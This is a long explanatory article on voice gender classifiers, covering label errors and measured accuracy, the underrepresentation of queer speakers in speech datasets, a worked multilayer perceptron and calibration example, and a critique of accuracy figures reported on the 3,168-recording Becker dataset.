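Gaido and colleagues considered using a classifier to label the speakers in the TED talks, but looked up the speakers' profiles instead, although this took much longer. They did not want the classifier's errors in their training data, and they expected it to make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. For example, programs that rely on pitch tend to confuse women with children, and labels based on voice are especially likely to be wrong for transgender speakers.

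### What 2% wrong labels do to a test

If 20 of the 1,000 recordings in a test set have the wrong label, a classifier that is right about every speaker scores 98%, because it disagrees with those 20 labels.

Now take a classifier that is right about 99% of speakers and whose mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. It agrees with the label on 99% of the 980 correctly labelled recordings, or about 970. It also agrees with 1% of the wrong labels, because there its own mistake matches the label's. Its score is about 97%. For a true accuracy a and a share e of wrong labels, the general formula is

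measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A true accuracy of 95% would come out as 93.2%.

When 2% of the labels are wrong, a classifier can still score above the 98% maximum given by this formula if it repeats some of the labelling errors. If annotators mistook some low-voiced women for men, a classifier that relies on pitch will probably do so too, and those answers will count as correct because they match the labels.

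If the classifier's errors and the label errors may be related, a measured accuracy of 98% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 96% to 100%. The classifier disagrees with 20 labels. If these are the 20 wrong labels, it is right about everyone. If they are 20 others, it is wrong about those speakers and also about the 20 whose wrong labels it agreed with. A half-point difference between two classifiers on such a test is very weak evidence of which is better.

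Label errors can produce an accuracy gap where none exists. Of the 41 errors that Hechmi and colleagues found in VoxCeleb, 32 were women labeled "male" and 9 were men labeled "female". Measured against the original labels, a perfect classifier would score 99.6% for the "female" group and 99.1% for the "male" group. Someone auditing it for fairness might conclude that it works slightly worse for men.

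These calculations assume that each recording has one correct label, but for some speakers the correct label depends on whether it refers to sex, gender identity or perceived gender.

### What researchers say the labels mean

Most of the 107 Interspeech papers that Sanchez and colleagues reviewed neither defined gender nor distinguished it from sex, so readers often cannot tell what the labels stand for. Only 16 mentioned perceived gender, and 9 used a definition that went beyond two categories. Gender was part of the analysis in all 107, because Sanchez and colleagues had excluded papers that mentioned it only to describe a balanced set of speakers. Definitions became somewhat more common towards the end of the period, but even in 2023 most papers used two categories or gave no definition.

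Sanchez and colleagues trace much of this to the data. Researchers who reuse a collection inherit its labels, and most collections have only "male" and "female". Recruiting new speakers doesn't necessarily help. Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, makes people choose male or female according to their official documents, even though countries such as Australia and Germany allow a third marker. People can add their gender identity separately.

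### Who is missing from the datasets

In *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) audited six English datasets that developers are likely to use to compare performance across groups, and two smaller ones that researchers made with queer speakers in mind. They use "queer" for LGBTQIA+ people in general, but could count speakers only by gender identity, because speech datasets rarely record anything else.

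| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Recruitment | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | five categories | paid | 1.44% |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | four categories | open call | 0% |
| Edinburgh Accents | 122 | own words | crowdsourced | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | male, female | crowdsourced | 0% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | male, female | paid | 0% |
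| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | male, female | volunteers | 0% |
| MAGES | 14 | own words | word of mouth, social media | 100% |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | own words | social media | 45% |

The 0.82% in Edinburgh Accents is one person, and the 1.44% in Casual Conversations is about 80 people. If a classifier got all 80 wrong, its accuracy on the whole collection would fall by 1.4 points. A separate accuracy figure for the 80 would be more informative but imprecise. If it were 90%, for instance, the margin of error would be nearly seven points either way.

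Fairspeech has a zero because its makers dropped its non-binary participants, whose recordings were too few to give reliable results. The zero for Common Voice may come from rounding. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, the datasheet for the version after the audited one, gives only whole percentages, so a few hundred clips out of 2.5 million would appear as zero. Even so, the 28 speakers in version 25.0 are only about one in 800 of those who stated a gender.

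Sheppard and colleagues attribute the shortage to four tensions between how AI developers usually collect speech and what queer people need. One is between scaling and inclusion. The audit found fewer queer speakers in Common Voice than in Edinburgh Accents, although anyone with a microphone can contribute to Common Voice and it has 778 times as many speakers. People who openly identify as queer risk discrimination, and a larger open call doesn't reduce that risk.

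Efficiency also conflicts with engagement, because earning a community's trust takes longer than crowdsourcing. After an ethics review, queer researchers recruited a combined 34 speakers for MAGES and the Palette through their own networks. But online recruitment can work when it's aimed at the right people. *TMASC* (Wong, 2026) describes a call through email and social media that reached 196 transmasculine people in three months of 2017, 66 of whom sent recordings.

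Fixed categories fit badly with how many queer people describe themselves. Common Voice treats "transgender" and "female/feminine" as alternatives, which could suggest that trans women aren't women and may put some people off contributing. When Wong let participants answer in their own words, many combined terms such as "man", "trans" and "non-binary". A developer training an ordinary voice gender classifier on these recordings has to translate each answer into "male" or "female", or leave the speaker out.

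The hardest conflict is between open access and speakers' control over their voices. Labelled recordings of transgender people would let developers measure how often a classifier misgenders them, but would also let someone train a program to pick transgender people out. Voices are difficult to anonymise, so a speaker identified only by a random number may still be recognisable. Others could also imitate the voice without permission. Sheppard and colleagues cite earlier abuses of other kinds of data, including using location data to target providers of trans healthcare and trying to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

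The collections handle this risk differently. Access to MAGES requires a meeting with its researcher about the intended use, and access to Wong's collection requires registration and a password. Casual Conversations and Fairspeech are freely available, but their licences permit only testing, not training. That compromise is sensible only if everyone keeps to it, and a licence can't stop someone who has already downloaded the files. Vetting each user protects speakers better, but fewer developers will go to the trouble of testing on their voices.

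## How a multilayer perceptron classifies a voice

A multilayer perceptron computes one score for "female" and one for "male" from the features and outputs the label with the higher score. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the scores fit the labels in the training data better.

### From features to probabilities

A hidden layer is a layer between the inputs and the output. Each unit in it multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. For all the units at once:

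h = g(W₁x + b₁)

Here x is the list of features, W₁ is a table of weights with one row per unit and one column per feature, b₁ is the list of biases, and h is the list of unit outputs. The function g acts on each sum separately. Ahmad and colleagues give two S-shaped options for g, tanh(z) and 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Many newer networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. A network can have several hidden layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

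The output layer has its own weights W₂ and biases b₂. It computes a score for each label, a = W₂h + b₂, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(a_k) / Σ e^(a_j)

where a_k is the score of label k, p_k is the softmax output for that label, and the sum runs over all labels j.

Suppose a woman speaks at 170 Hz and her formants are 1,200 Hz apart. In an invented training set, pitch averages 150 Hz with a standard deviation of 40 Hz, and formant spacing averages 1,100 Hz with a standard deviation of 100 Hz. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives standardised inputs of 0.5 for pitch and 1.0 for spacing. Take a network with two ReLU units, biases of zero and weights that keep the arithmetic easy:

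- Hidden unit 1: max(0, 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0) = 1.0
- Hidden unit 2: max(0, −1.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 1.0) = 0.5
- Female score: 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Male score: −0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2

The softmax output for "female" is e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.646, which leaves 0.354 for "male". The network labels her correctly, but by a small margin.

### One training step

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the correct label. Here it is −ln 0.646 = 0.437, and it would be zero if the output were 1. A training step computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

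The calculation is called backpropagation because it runs backwards from the output. With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is the output minus the target. That is 0.646 − 1 = −0.354 for "female" and 0.354 − 0 = 0.354 for "male". The gradient for a weight in the output layer is the derivative for its score times the output of the hidden unit that the weight multiplies.

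The same two errors pass back through the output weights to the hidden units. Unit 1 receives 0.6 × (−0.354) − 0.4 × 0.354 = −0.354, and unit 2 receives −0.4 × (−0.354) + 0.4 × 0.354 = 0.283. Multiplying these values by the inputs gives the gradients for the first layer. If a ReLU unit's sum had been negative, its weights would have stayed the same, because a small change to them would not have affected the output.

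With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight changes by a tenth of its gradient:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to unit 1 | 1.0 | −0.177 | 1.018 |
| Spacing to unit 1 | 0.5 | −0.354 | 0.535 |
| Pitch to unit 2 | −1.0 | 0.142 | −1.014 |
| Spacing to unit 2 | 1.0 | 0.283 | 0.972 |
| Unit 1 to female | 0.6 | −0.354 | 0.635 |
| Unit 2 to female | −0.4 | −0.177 | −0.382 |
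| Unit 1 to male | −0.4 | 0.354 | −0.435 |
| Unit 2 to male | 0.4 | 0.177 | 0.382 |

The four biases also move by about 0.03 each. A second forward pass with the new values gives 0.710 for "female", and the loss falls to 0.343. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a batch of recordings before each step and makes many passes, called epochs, through the whole training set.

### Scaling the features and knowing when to stop

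Developers standardise features because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input. If the inputs in the table's example had been 170 and 1,200 instead of 0.5 and 1.0, the same error at unit 1 would have changed the weight on formant spacing by more than 40 in one step, instead of by 0.035. A learning rate small enough to prevent this would make the weights on small-valued features change very slowly. Some optimisers adjust the step size for each weight, which reduces the problem.

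The averages and standard deviations should come from the training set alone, or information about the test recordings leaks into the classifier. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) recomputes both from the training portion of each data split.

Early stopping limits overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training recordings that don't carry over to others. The developer sets aside some recordings as a validation set, computes the loss on them after every epoch, and stops training when the loss no longer falls. The developer can't use the test set for this, because that would mean choosing the network that happens to do best on it.

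Stopping training when the loss is lowest can produce a different network from stopping when accuracy is highest. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network to classify images. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images rose. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given better probabilities but more wrong labels.

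### What a hidden layer adds to logistic regression

With two labels, the softmax output depends only on the difference between the scores:

p_female = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_female − a_male)))

Without a hidden layer, that difference is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the network is a logistic regression. The boundary between "female" and "male" is then a cut-off value with one feature, a straight line with two and a plane with three.

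A cut-off fails when one group lies between two parts of the other. In the Finnish survey, typical pitch was 101 Hz for men in their twenties, 192 Hz for women of that age and 239 Hz for boys up to ten. Imagine a collection with just these three groups. Any cut-off on pitch that puts the women on the "female" side puts the boys there too. Two ReLU units can solve this. For a pitch of f hertz, let h₁ = max(0, f − 140) and h₂ = max(0, f − 200), and let the female score exceed the male score by

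h₁ − 3h₂ − 25

The difference is −25 for the men, 27 for the women and −43 for the boys, so all three get the right label. The female region is now a band from 165 to 217.5 Hz. But the network would label a girl with the typical pitch of 237 Hz "male", because the invented collection had no girls. A more flexible boundary can fit gaps in a dataset as easily as real differences between voices.

A hidden layer adds little when one feature, or one weighted sum of features, nearly separates the classes. Pitch comes close to this in adults, and so does a weighted sum of the features from large pretrained speech models. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) found that the direction in which these features vary most encodes pitch and related characteristics such as gender. In Olijslager and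 colleagues' test on speaker embeddings, the MLP beat a linear classifier by only 1.3 percentage points.

An MLP can also do much worse than a classifier with a flat boundary. On the Korean telephone speech, the best MLP that Ahmad and colleagues trained scored 74.2%, while a support vector machine with a flat boundary scored 87.2%, about three points below the best support vector machine with a curved one. An MLP can approximate a flat boundary as closely as needed, so the problem was probably the training. Ahmad and colleagues report only three combinations of learning rate and momentum (a setting that carries part of each training step over into the next), and all three scored between 73% and 75%.

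### A hundred thousand parameters for 3,168 recordings

*Voice Gender Recognition Using Deep Learning* (Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken, 2016) describes a much larger network, trained on the Becker dataset. It takes 20 acoustic features and has four hidden layers, of 64, 256, 256 and 64 units, followed by two outputs. A layer with m inputs and n units has m × n weights and n biases:

| Layer | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
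|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 64 | 1,280 | 64 | 1,344 |
| 64 to 256 | 16,384 | 256 | 16,640 |
| 256 to 256 | 65,536 | 256 | 65,792 |
| 256 to 64 | 16,384 | 64 | 16,448 |
| 64 to 2 | 128 | 2 | 130 |
| Total | 99,712 | 642 | 100,354 |

The dataset has 3,168 recordings with 20 features each, or 63,360 values, which is fewer than the number of parameters in the network. In each of five rounds, Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken set aside 20% of the recordings for testing and 10% for validation, so the network had about 45 parameters per training recording. A logistic regression on the same features has 21 parameters.

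A network this size can probably memorise its training set, so its accuracy there is a poor guide to how well it will classify new recordings. It may still classify them well. Guo and colleagues note that very large networks often generalise better than smaller ones, even though they can easily fit their training data.

Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken used dropout to limit overfitting. It sets a random quarter of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so that later layers can't depend on any single unit. They trained for 150 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and the Nadam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, and this equals cross-entropy when every target is 0 or 1. The paper doesn't mention early stopping or feature scaling, although its 20 features can differ greatly in size. These include frequencies in kilohertz,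 mostly well below 1, and the kurtosis of the spectrum, which is 3 for a bell curve and can be far higher for a spectrum with sharp peaks.

### The decision threshold

The network picks the label with the higher score, so it answers "female" whenever the softmax output for that label exceeds 0.5. A developer can change this threshold without retraining. The 2016 network reached 96.74% accuracy, but it labelled 72 of 1,584 female recordings "male" and only 31 of 1,584 male recordings "female". Lowering the threshold for "female" would correct some of the 72 errors but add to the 31. The developer should use the validation set to choose the new threshold.

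The best threshold also depends on the proportion of men and women among the voices to be classified. *Modeling Consistency in a Speaker Independent Continuous Speech Recognition System* (Konig, Morgan and colleagues, early 1990s) used 2,830 sentences by men and 1,160 by women for training. A network trained on such a mix tends to favour "male" for ambiguous voices, which is sensible only if men are as common among the voices it will classify. Suppose it outputs 0.40 for "female", or odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. For a population with equal numbers of men and women, the odds should be multiplied by 2,830 / 1,160 = 2.44, which gives 1.63, or a probability of 0.62, and changes the label to "female".

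Developers can make a similar correction during training by giving errors on the rarer class more weight in the loss. They can also use two thresholds and have the program output no label for scores between them.

### Why 0.99 need not mean 99%

Softmax outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1, but the formula doesn't ensure that they match how often the classifier is right. If every output weight in the worked example were ten times as large, every voice would still get the same label as before, but the scores would be 4 and −2 and the output for "female" would rise from 0.646 to 0.998.

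Even after a network labels nearly all its training recordings correctly, training can still reduce the loss by enlarging the network's weights. Guo and colleagues give this as a reason why large networks tend to be overconfident. In their experiments, networks were more overconfident when they had more layers or units, or weaker penalties on large weights. However, a five-layer network was well calibrated, and they cite a 2005 study in which the neural networks of the time usually gave good probabilities on two-class tasks. A small gender MLP may therefore be well calibrated too, but the developer has to check.

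The network can also be overconfident about unfamiliar sounds. Suppose a small boy squeals at 500 Hz, with formants 1,200 Hz apart. His standardised pitch is 8.75, and the example network, with its original weights, outputs 0.9999 for "female". Boys and girls of that age have nearly the same pitch, so the true probability should be near one half. The score keeps growing with distance from the boundary, even where the training set had no recordings.

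### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the recordings to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, it is right about 80%. Confidence here means the softmax output for the chosen label, which with two labels is at least 0.5. To measure calibration, one sorts the test recordings into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram, in which a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

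ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of recordings in bin m and n is the total. Here is an invented test with 1,000 recordings:

| Confidence | Recordings | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
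| 0.9–1.0 | 900 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The ECE is only 0.026, but in the top bin the classifier makes 27 errors where its outputs imply 9, so anyone who relies on "99%" will see three times as many errors as expected. The lower bins have too few recordings to measure calibration precisely, since with 20 recordings the margin of error on the accuracy is about 20 percentage points. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore also reports measures that need no bins, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

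*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a simple remedy called temperature scaling, in which the developer divides all the scores by a constant T, tuned on held-out recordings after training. With T = 2, scores of 4 and −2 become 2 and −1, and the output falls from 0.998 to 0.953. Accuracy stays the same because the labels don't change.

A constant fitted to one kind of recording may not suit another. The evidence for this comes from related tasks. *On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models* (2024) tested a program that works out who speaks when. The program's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.3% on the kinds of recordings it was trained on, but on unfamiliar meetings it was overconfident at every level of confidence. In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025), a correction aimed at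 overconfident outputs reduced the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 on very noisy speech.

Even badly calibrated outputs can be useful for ranking. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) examined a program that distinguishes children's, women's and men's voices, and found that its confidence scores were higher when it identified the speaker type correctly. A developer could send the least confident cases to a human listener without knowing how often classifications with a score of 0.8 are correct.

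Calibration, like accuracy, is measured against the labels. If annotators assigned the labels by ear, a calibrated output of 0.99 for a label means there is a 99% chance that an annotator would choose it.

### From 386 parameters to pretrained speech models

Konig and colleagues built a network with 13 inputs: pitch and 12 coefficients describing the spectral envelope, averaged over a sentence. With 24 hidden units and two outputs, it had 386 parameters, about 1/260 as many as the 2016 network. It classified 98.3% of 600 test sentences correctly. They wanted to improve speech recognition by adapting it to the speaker's gender, but the share of wrong words fell only from 10.6% to 10.2%, which was not statistically significant.

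Later designs mostly changed the inputs. To cope with compressed sound from video, *Gender Identification Using A General Audio Classifier* fed statistics of the spectrum over one-second windows to a set of neural networks. Rahimi Azghadi, Bonyadi and Shah-Hosseini (2007), in *Gender classification based on feedforward backpropagation neural network*, used only pitch and reported about 96% accuracy on one-second segments.

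Today the MLP is often a small "head" that takes its inputs from a large pretrained speech model. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) uses a typical head, which averages the model's features over all frames and passes them through one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units. The head's equations are the same as in the worked example, but the pretrained model has already done most of the nonlinear processing.

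In *Vox-Profile*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several pretrained models, each with a similar classification head. Accuracy for speaker sex ranged from 94.3% with the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to 98.0% with the largest. On TIMIT, their classifier reached 99.5%, compared with 99.4% for an earlier one. They left out recordings shorter than three seconds, which they considered too short to judge reliably.

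*MERaLiON-GR* (MERaLiON Team, August 2026) presents a classifier for English and Southeast Asian languages. Training also adjusts the pretrained model slightly, and a two-layer head reduces each voice to 256 numbers and then to two scores. The classifier beat Vox-Profile on 12 of 15 public test sets and tied on one. Its accuracy ranged from 87.2% on a collection of emotional Thai speech to 100% on three other sets. On two-second segments of everyday recordings from Singapore, it scored 91% to 95%, compared with 87% to 91% for Vox-Profile.

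The team trained the classifier with label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. In the usual two-class version, their setting of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. For a voice with a target of 0.95, the loss is then lowest at an output of 0.95, even if the classifier never gets that voice wrong. An output of 0.95 may therefore correspond to quite a different error rate than the same output from a classifier trained without smoothing.

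Many developers now use an existing classifier instead of training their own. *Beyond Controllability* (2026) uses a Vox-Profile classifier unchanged to check the gender of synthetic voices. *Emilia2* (2026) tested the same classifier and a rival on read speech in nine languages, where they scored 93.8% and 93.6%. The MERaLiON Team reports 99.7% for Vox-Profile on both the English and the Khmer parts of the collection that *Emilia2* drew on. Unfamiliar languages alone therefore don't convincingly explain the lower score in *Emilia2*, and differences in the choice of recordings or in the test procedure may account for some of the gap.

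General-purpose language models that accept sound are less reliable when asked directly for a speaker's gender. One that the MERaLiON Team prompted to answer "Female" or "Male" was right on 97.2% of one English collection but only 49.6% of another. Such models may still contain the information internally. Rahul and colleagues averaged the internal activity of a different model, Gemma-4-12B, over each TIMIT recording and trained a single linear layer, with no hidden layer, on the resulting 3,840 numbers. On speakers absent from training, the linear layer reached a macro-F1 score, which counts both genders equally, of 0.998 out of 1.

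## The accuracy figures reported on one dataset of 3,168 recordings

The 2016 network with 100,354 parameters is one of many voice gender classifiers trained on the Becker dataset, which Kory Becker published on GitHub in June 2016. The dataset is a table with one row of acoustic features for each of 3,168 recordings, 1,584 labelled "male" and 1,584 labelled "female".

Becker later recomputed the features in a way that raised test accuracy by ten points or more, and people still cite both the old and new figures. This makes results from different papers harder to compare, even though everyone has the same rows.

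### Four collections and no speaker column

Becker's project page, *Voice Gender* (primaryobjects, 2016), lists four collections as the source of the recordings. One is a set of short sentences from McGill University. In *TSP Speech Database*, Kabal (2018) describes how 12 women and 12 men each read 60 sentences in a single sitting, in a room without echoes. One man's recordings were lost, leaving 1,378 recordings of 23 adults. The set also includes 66 recordings of two girls aged 10 and 12.

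Another source, CMU ARCTIC, was designed for building synthetic voices, which requires many sentences from a few people. Kominek and Black report in *The CMU Arctic Speech Databases* that the first release had three men and one woman, each reading about 1,100 sentences in a studio. That is about 4,500 recordings, more than the 3,168 in Becker's table, so Becker cannot have used them all.

The Harvard-Haskins collection contains recordings of speakers repeating alternating syllables at an even pace, "like a metronome" (Patel, 1999, *speech-timing database*), rather than ordinary speech. VoxForge, the last of the four, collects recordings from volunteers for open-source speech recognition.

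Becker doesn't give the number of recordings from each collection. If the table includes all the adult recordings from McGill, 23 people account for 43% of its rows.

The table has 20 feature columns and a label, but doesn't identify the speakers. The original collections do. Kabal's file names begin with a code for each person, and Kabal recommends reserving four people's recordings for testing. The version of VoxForge that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, puts all of a speaker's clips in the same part of the data. Anyone with only Becker's table must split the rows at random, which probably puts the same people in the training and test sets and makes accuracy look higher than it would be for new speakers.

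OpenML, a data-sharing site, hosts a copy of the table titled *Gender-Recognition-by-Voice*. Its column statistics show exactly 3,166 distinct values in each of eight columns, two fewer than the number of rows, most likely because two rows are duplicates.

Becker's table also appears to circulate under another author's name, with a new identifier. Garain (2020), in *Gender Recognition from Voice*, describes a file with 3,168 rows, 21 columns and the same acoustic measurements. A paper that cites Garain and one that cites Becker may therefore look as if they used independent data.

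### How a 280 Hz limit raised accuracy

Becker first reported a best test accuracy of 89%. According to an undated update on the primaryobjects page, restricting the analysis to frequencies from 0 to 280 Hz raised this to 99%. The table shows Becker's test accuracies before and after the change. The earlier figures for the support vector machine and the stacked model, which combines several classifiers, come from a comparison table Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken published with their 2016 network. The later figures are on OpenML.

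| Classifier | Original features | 0–280 Hz features |
|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 50% | 50% |
| Cut-off on frequency | 59% | – |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 98% |
| Decision tree | 78% | 97% |
| Boosted trees | 84% | – |
| Support vector machine | 85% | 99% |
| Random forest | 87% | 98% |
| XGBoost | 87% | 99% |
| Stacked model | 89% | – |

The recordings and labels stayed the same, so the original features must have been poor. Pitch in particular can't have been measured well. A decision tree splits on the most useful cut-off in any column, yet it reached only 78%. One split on an accurate mean pitch column should have done much better, since Levitan and colleagues got 87% on telephone calls using only a cut-off on mean pitch.

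A few wild readings can ruin a mean. Suppose a man speaks at a steady 110 Hz, but the pitch tracker reports 5,000 Hz for two frames in every hundred, perhaps during an "s". His mean pitch comes out as

0.98 × 110 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 208 Hz

which is typical of a young woman. If the tracker can't report anything above 280 Hz, the same two errors raise his mean to at most 113 Hz.

The limit also changes the columns that describe the spectrum, such as its mean and median frequency. When calculated over a wide frequency range, these depend heavily on the consonants spoken and the amount of microphone hiss, but below 280 Hz they depend mostly on the lowest harmonics of the voice.

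Becker also mentions a "sound threshold of 15%", which presumably excludes the quietest parts of each recording, but doesn't say whether the original analysis used the same threshold. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this setting.

With the new features, the choice of classifier hardly matters. Logistic regression was 18 points less accurate than the best classifier with the original features, but only one point less accurate with the new ones.

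### What remains of the formants

The 280 Hz limit removes nearly all information about the vocal tract. By the tube formula, the first formant is around 500 Hz for a man and 600 Hz for a woman. Even in "ee", which has one of the lowest first formants of any vowel, that formant is usually near or above 280 Hz. The third and fourth formants, which are better guides to the length of the tract, are ten or more times the limit.

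The ranges of the columns confirm this. Gevin (2022), in *Gender Recognition by Voice*, gives the lowest and highest value in each column, in kilohertz. Here are some of them in hertz:

| Column | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency of the spectrum | 39 | 185 | 251 |
| Upper quartile of the spectrum | 43 | 226 | 273 |
| Mean pitch | 56 | 141 | 238 |
| Highest pitch | 103 | 271 | 279 |
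| Mean dominant frequency | 8 | 766 | 2,958 |
| Highest dominant frequency | 8 | 4,992 | 21,867 |

Only the four columns based on the dominant frequency, the strongest frequency at each moment, go above 280 Hz. In a vowel, the strongest harmonic is often near the first formant, so the mean dominant frequency may contain some imprecise information about that formant. But it also depends on consonants and on the recording equipment. A recording can contain a frequency of 21,867 Hz only if it has at least 43,734 samples per second, whereas the VoxForge folder that Becker links to holds recordings with 8,000 samples per second. These columns may therefore reflect where a recording came from more than the speaker's vocal tract.

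Gevin's logistic regression made no detectable use of the dominant-frequency features. Gevin first dropped three redundant columns, including the range of the dominant frequency, which is its maximum minus its minimum. The weights on the three remaining dominant-frequency columns were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with p-values of 0.79 to 0.99. Gevin then removed features one by one as long as this improved a score that combined fit to the training data with a penalty for each feature kept. The procedure removed all three dominant-frequency columns, and the remaining eight features gave 97.6% accuracy on the test set, slightly more than the 97.2% with all 17.

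Many of the other columns are indirect measures of pitch. A man with a pitch of 110 Hz has two harmonics below 280 Hz, at 110 and 220 Hz, so the energy in his voice is spread over a wide part of that range. A woman with a pitch of 200 Hz has only one, and the energy in her voice is concentrated around it. This probably explains why Gevin found that the spread of the spectrum and mean pitch were among the columns most strongly correlated with the label. The table is almost entirely a record of pitch, though the relative strength of the harmonics also depends on how breathy the voice is.

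Even the pitch columns contain errors. In three quarters of the recordings (2,376), the highest pitch is above 254 Hz. Only 1,584 recordings are of women, so at least 792 of these are of men, which is half of all the men's recordings. Men reading aloud or repeating syllables seldom go that high, which is more than an octave above their usual pitch. The limit seems to have made the tracker's errors smaller without eliminating them.

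### The 140 Hz threshold

After the change, Becker's decision tree relied mainly on mean pitch, classifying voices below 140 Hz as "male" and those above it as "female".

That cut-off depends on the dataset. Half the recordings are labelled "male", so a good cut-off has to divide the table roughly in half. This one does so almost exactly, because the median of the mean pitch column is 140.5 Hz. If pitch is normally distributed, a cut-off at 140 Hz would misclassify about 27% of the men and 5% of the women who read aloud in the smoking study, compared with 12% of each at 156 Hz.

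According to the description on OpenML, some men speak at a higher pitch and may be classified as female even though their resonance differs from women's. The description also suggests looking for a difference in resonance between male and female voices. The table is badly suited to this, because the 280 Hz limit removed the frequencies at which the difference would show. A developer who wants to classify high-voiced men correctly would have to use the sound files, which Becker published separately.

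### Which version did the 2016 network use?

Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken report 96.74% accuracy, averaged over five rounds of testing that together covered every recording once. The network misclassified 31 recordings of men and 72 of women, for error rates of 2.0% and 4.5%. Their paper compares its accuracy with Becker's original figures, the highest of which is 89%, so the network appears to improve on the best earlier classifier by nearly eight points.

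The comparison is fair only if the network also had the original features, and the publications don't show whether it did. Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken link to the file on GitHub, but Becker could replace that file without changing its address. The date of the update is unclear, but it could have come before Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken published in December 2016, about six months after Becker created the project. Becker's online demonstration, *What is Your Voice Gender?* (Becker, 2016), still gave 89% after its own update in October 2017, but Becker may have left an old classifier running there.

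The paper prints the original baselines and doesn't mention a frequency limit. Both facts favour the original version, but neither is strong evidence. The primaryobjects page still lists the old accuracy for logistic regression and most other classifiers, and adds the new result only for XGBoost, so anyone who copied figures from Becker could easily have combined old baselines with new data.

Buyukyilmaz and Cibikdiken almost certainly used the later version, and their reported accuracy is better evidence of this. On the original features, Becker's stacked model misclassified about 11% of the test recordings. To misclassify only 3.3%, an ordinary MLP would have had to make about 70% fewer errors with the same poorly measured features. On the 0–280 Hz features, an accuracy of 96.74% is unremarkable.

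In that case, logistic regression did at least as well. Becker reports 98% for it. Gevin got 97.2% on 634 test recordings, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The reduced version that scored 97.6% has only nine parameters, while the MLP has about 11,000 times as many. The apparent eight-point gain from a neural network would then come from measuring pitch properly.

Two other classifiers, like the MLP, misclassified women more often than men. Gevin's full logistic regression misclassified 13 of 306 women (4.2%) and 5 of 328 men (1.5%). A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each recording the most common label among the 49 training recordings most similar to it, misclassified 8.0% of women and 2.5% of men.

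### Later papers on the same recordings

Tholeti, Ghanta and colleagues (2022), in *Vocal source builds divergence in gender recognition*, compared four classifiers on the Becker dataset and ranked an MLP first:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Test recordings | Men misclassified | Women misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 96.84% | 317 | 0 | 10 |
| Random forest | 96.42% | 951 | 16 | 18 |
| Decision tree | 96.21% | 951 | 19 | 17 |
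| Logistic regression | 89.37% | 951 | 25 | 76 |

The numbers of test recordings are the sums of the correct and incorrect classifications that Tholeti and colleagues report. By these totals, the MLP was tested on a tenth of the data and the others on three tenths. The MLP may also have had more recordings to learn from. Tholeti and colleagues write that they split the data into two folds for the MLP, but that would normally mean testing on 1,584 recordings at a time, so the procedure is hard to reconstruct.

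The MLP leads the random forest by 0.42 points, or little more than one recording out of 317. With so few recordings, the margin of error on the MLP's accuracy alone is nearly two points, so the ranking of the top three means very little. The random forest and the decision tree made about as many errors on men as on women, which suggests that the imbalance in the other classifiers depends partly on how they use the features.

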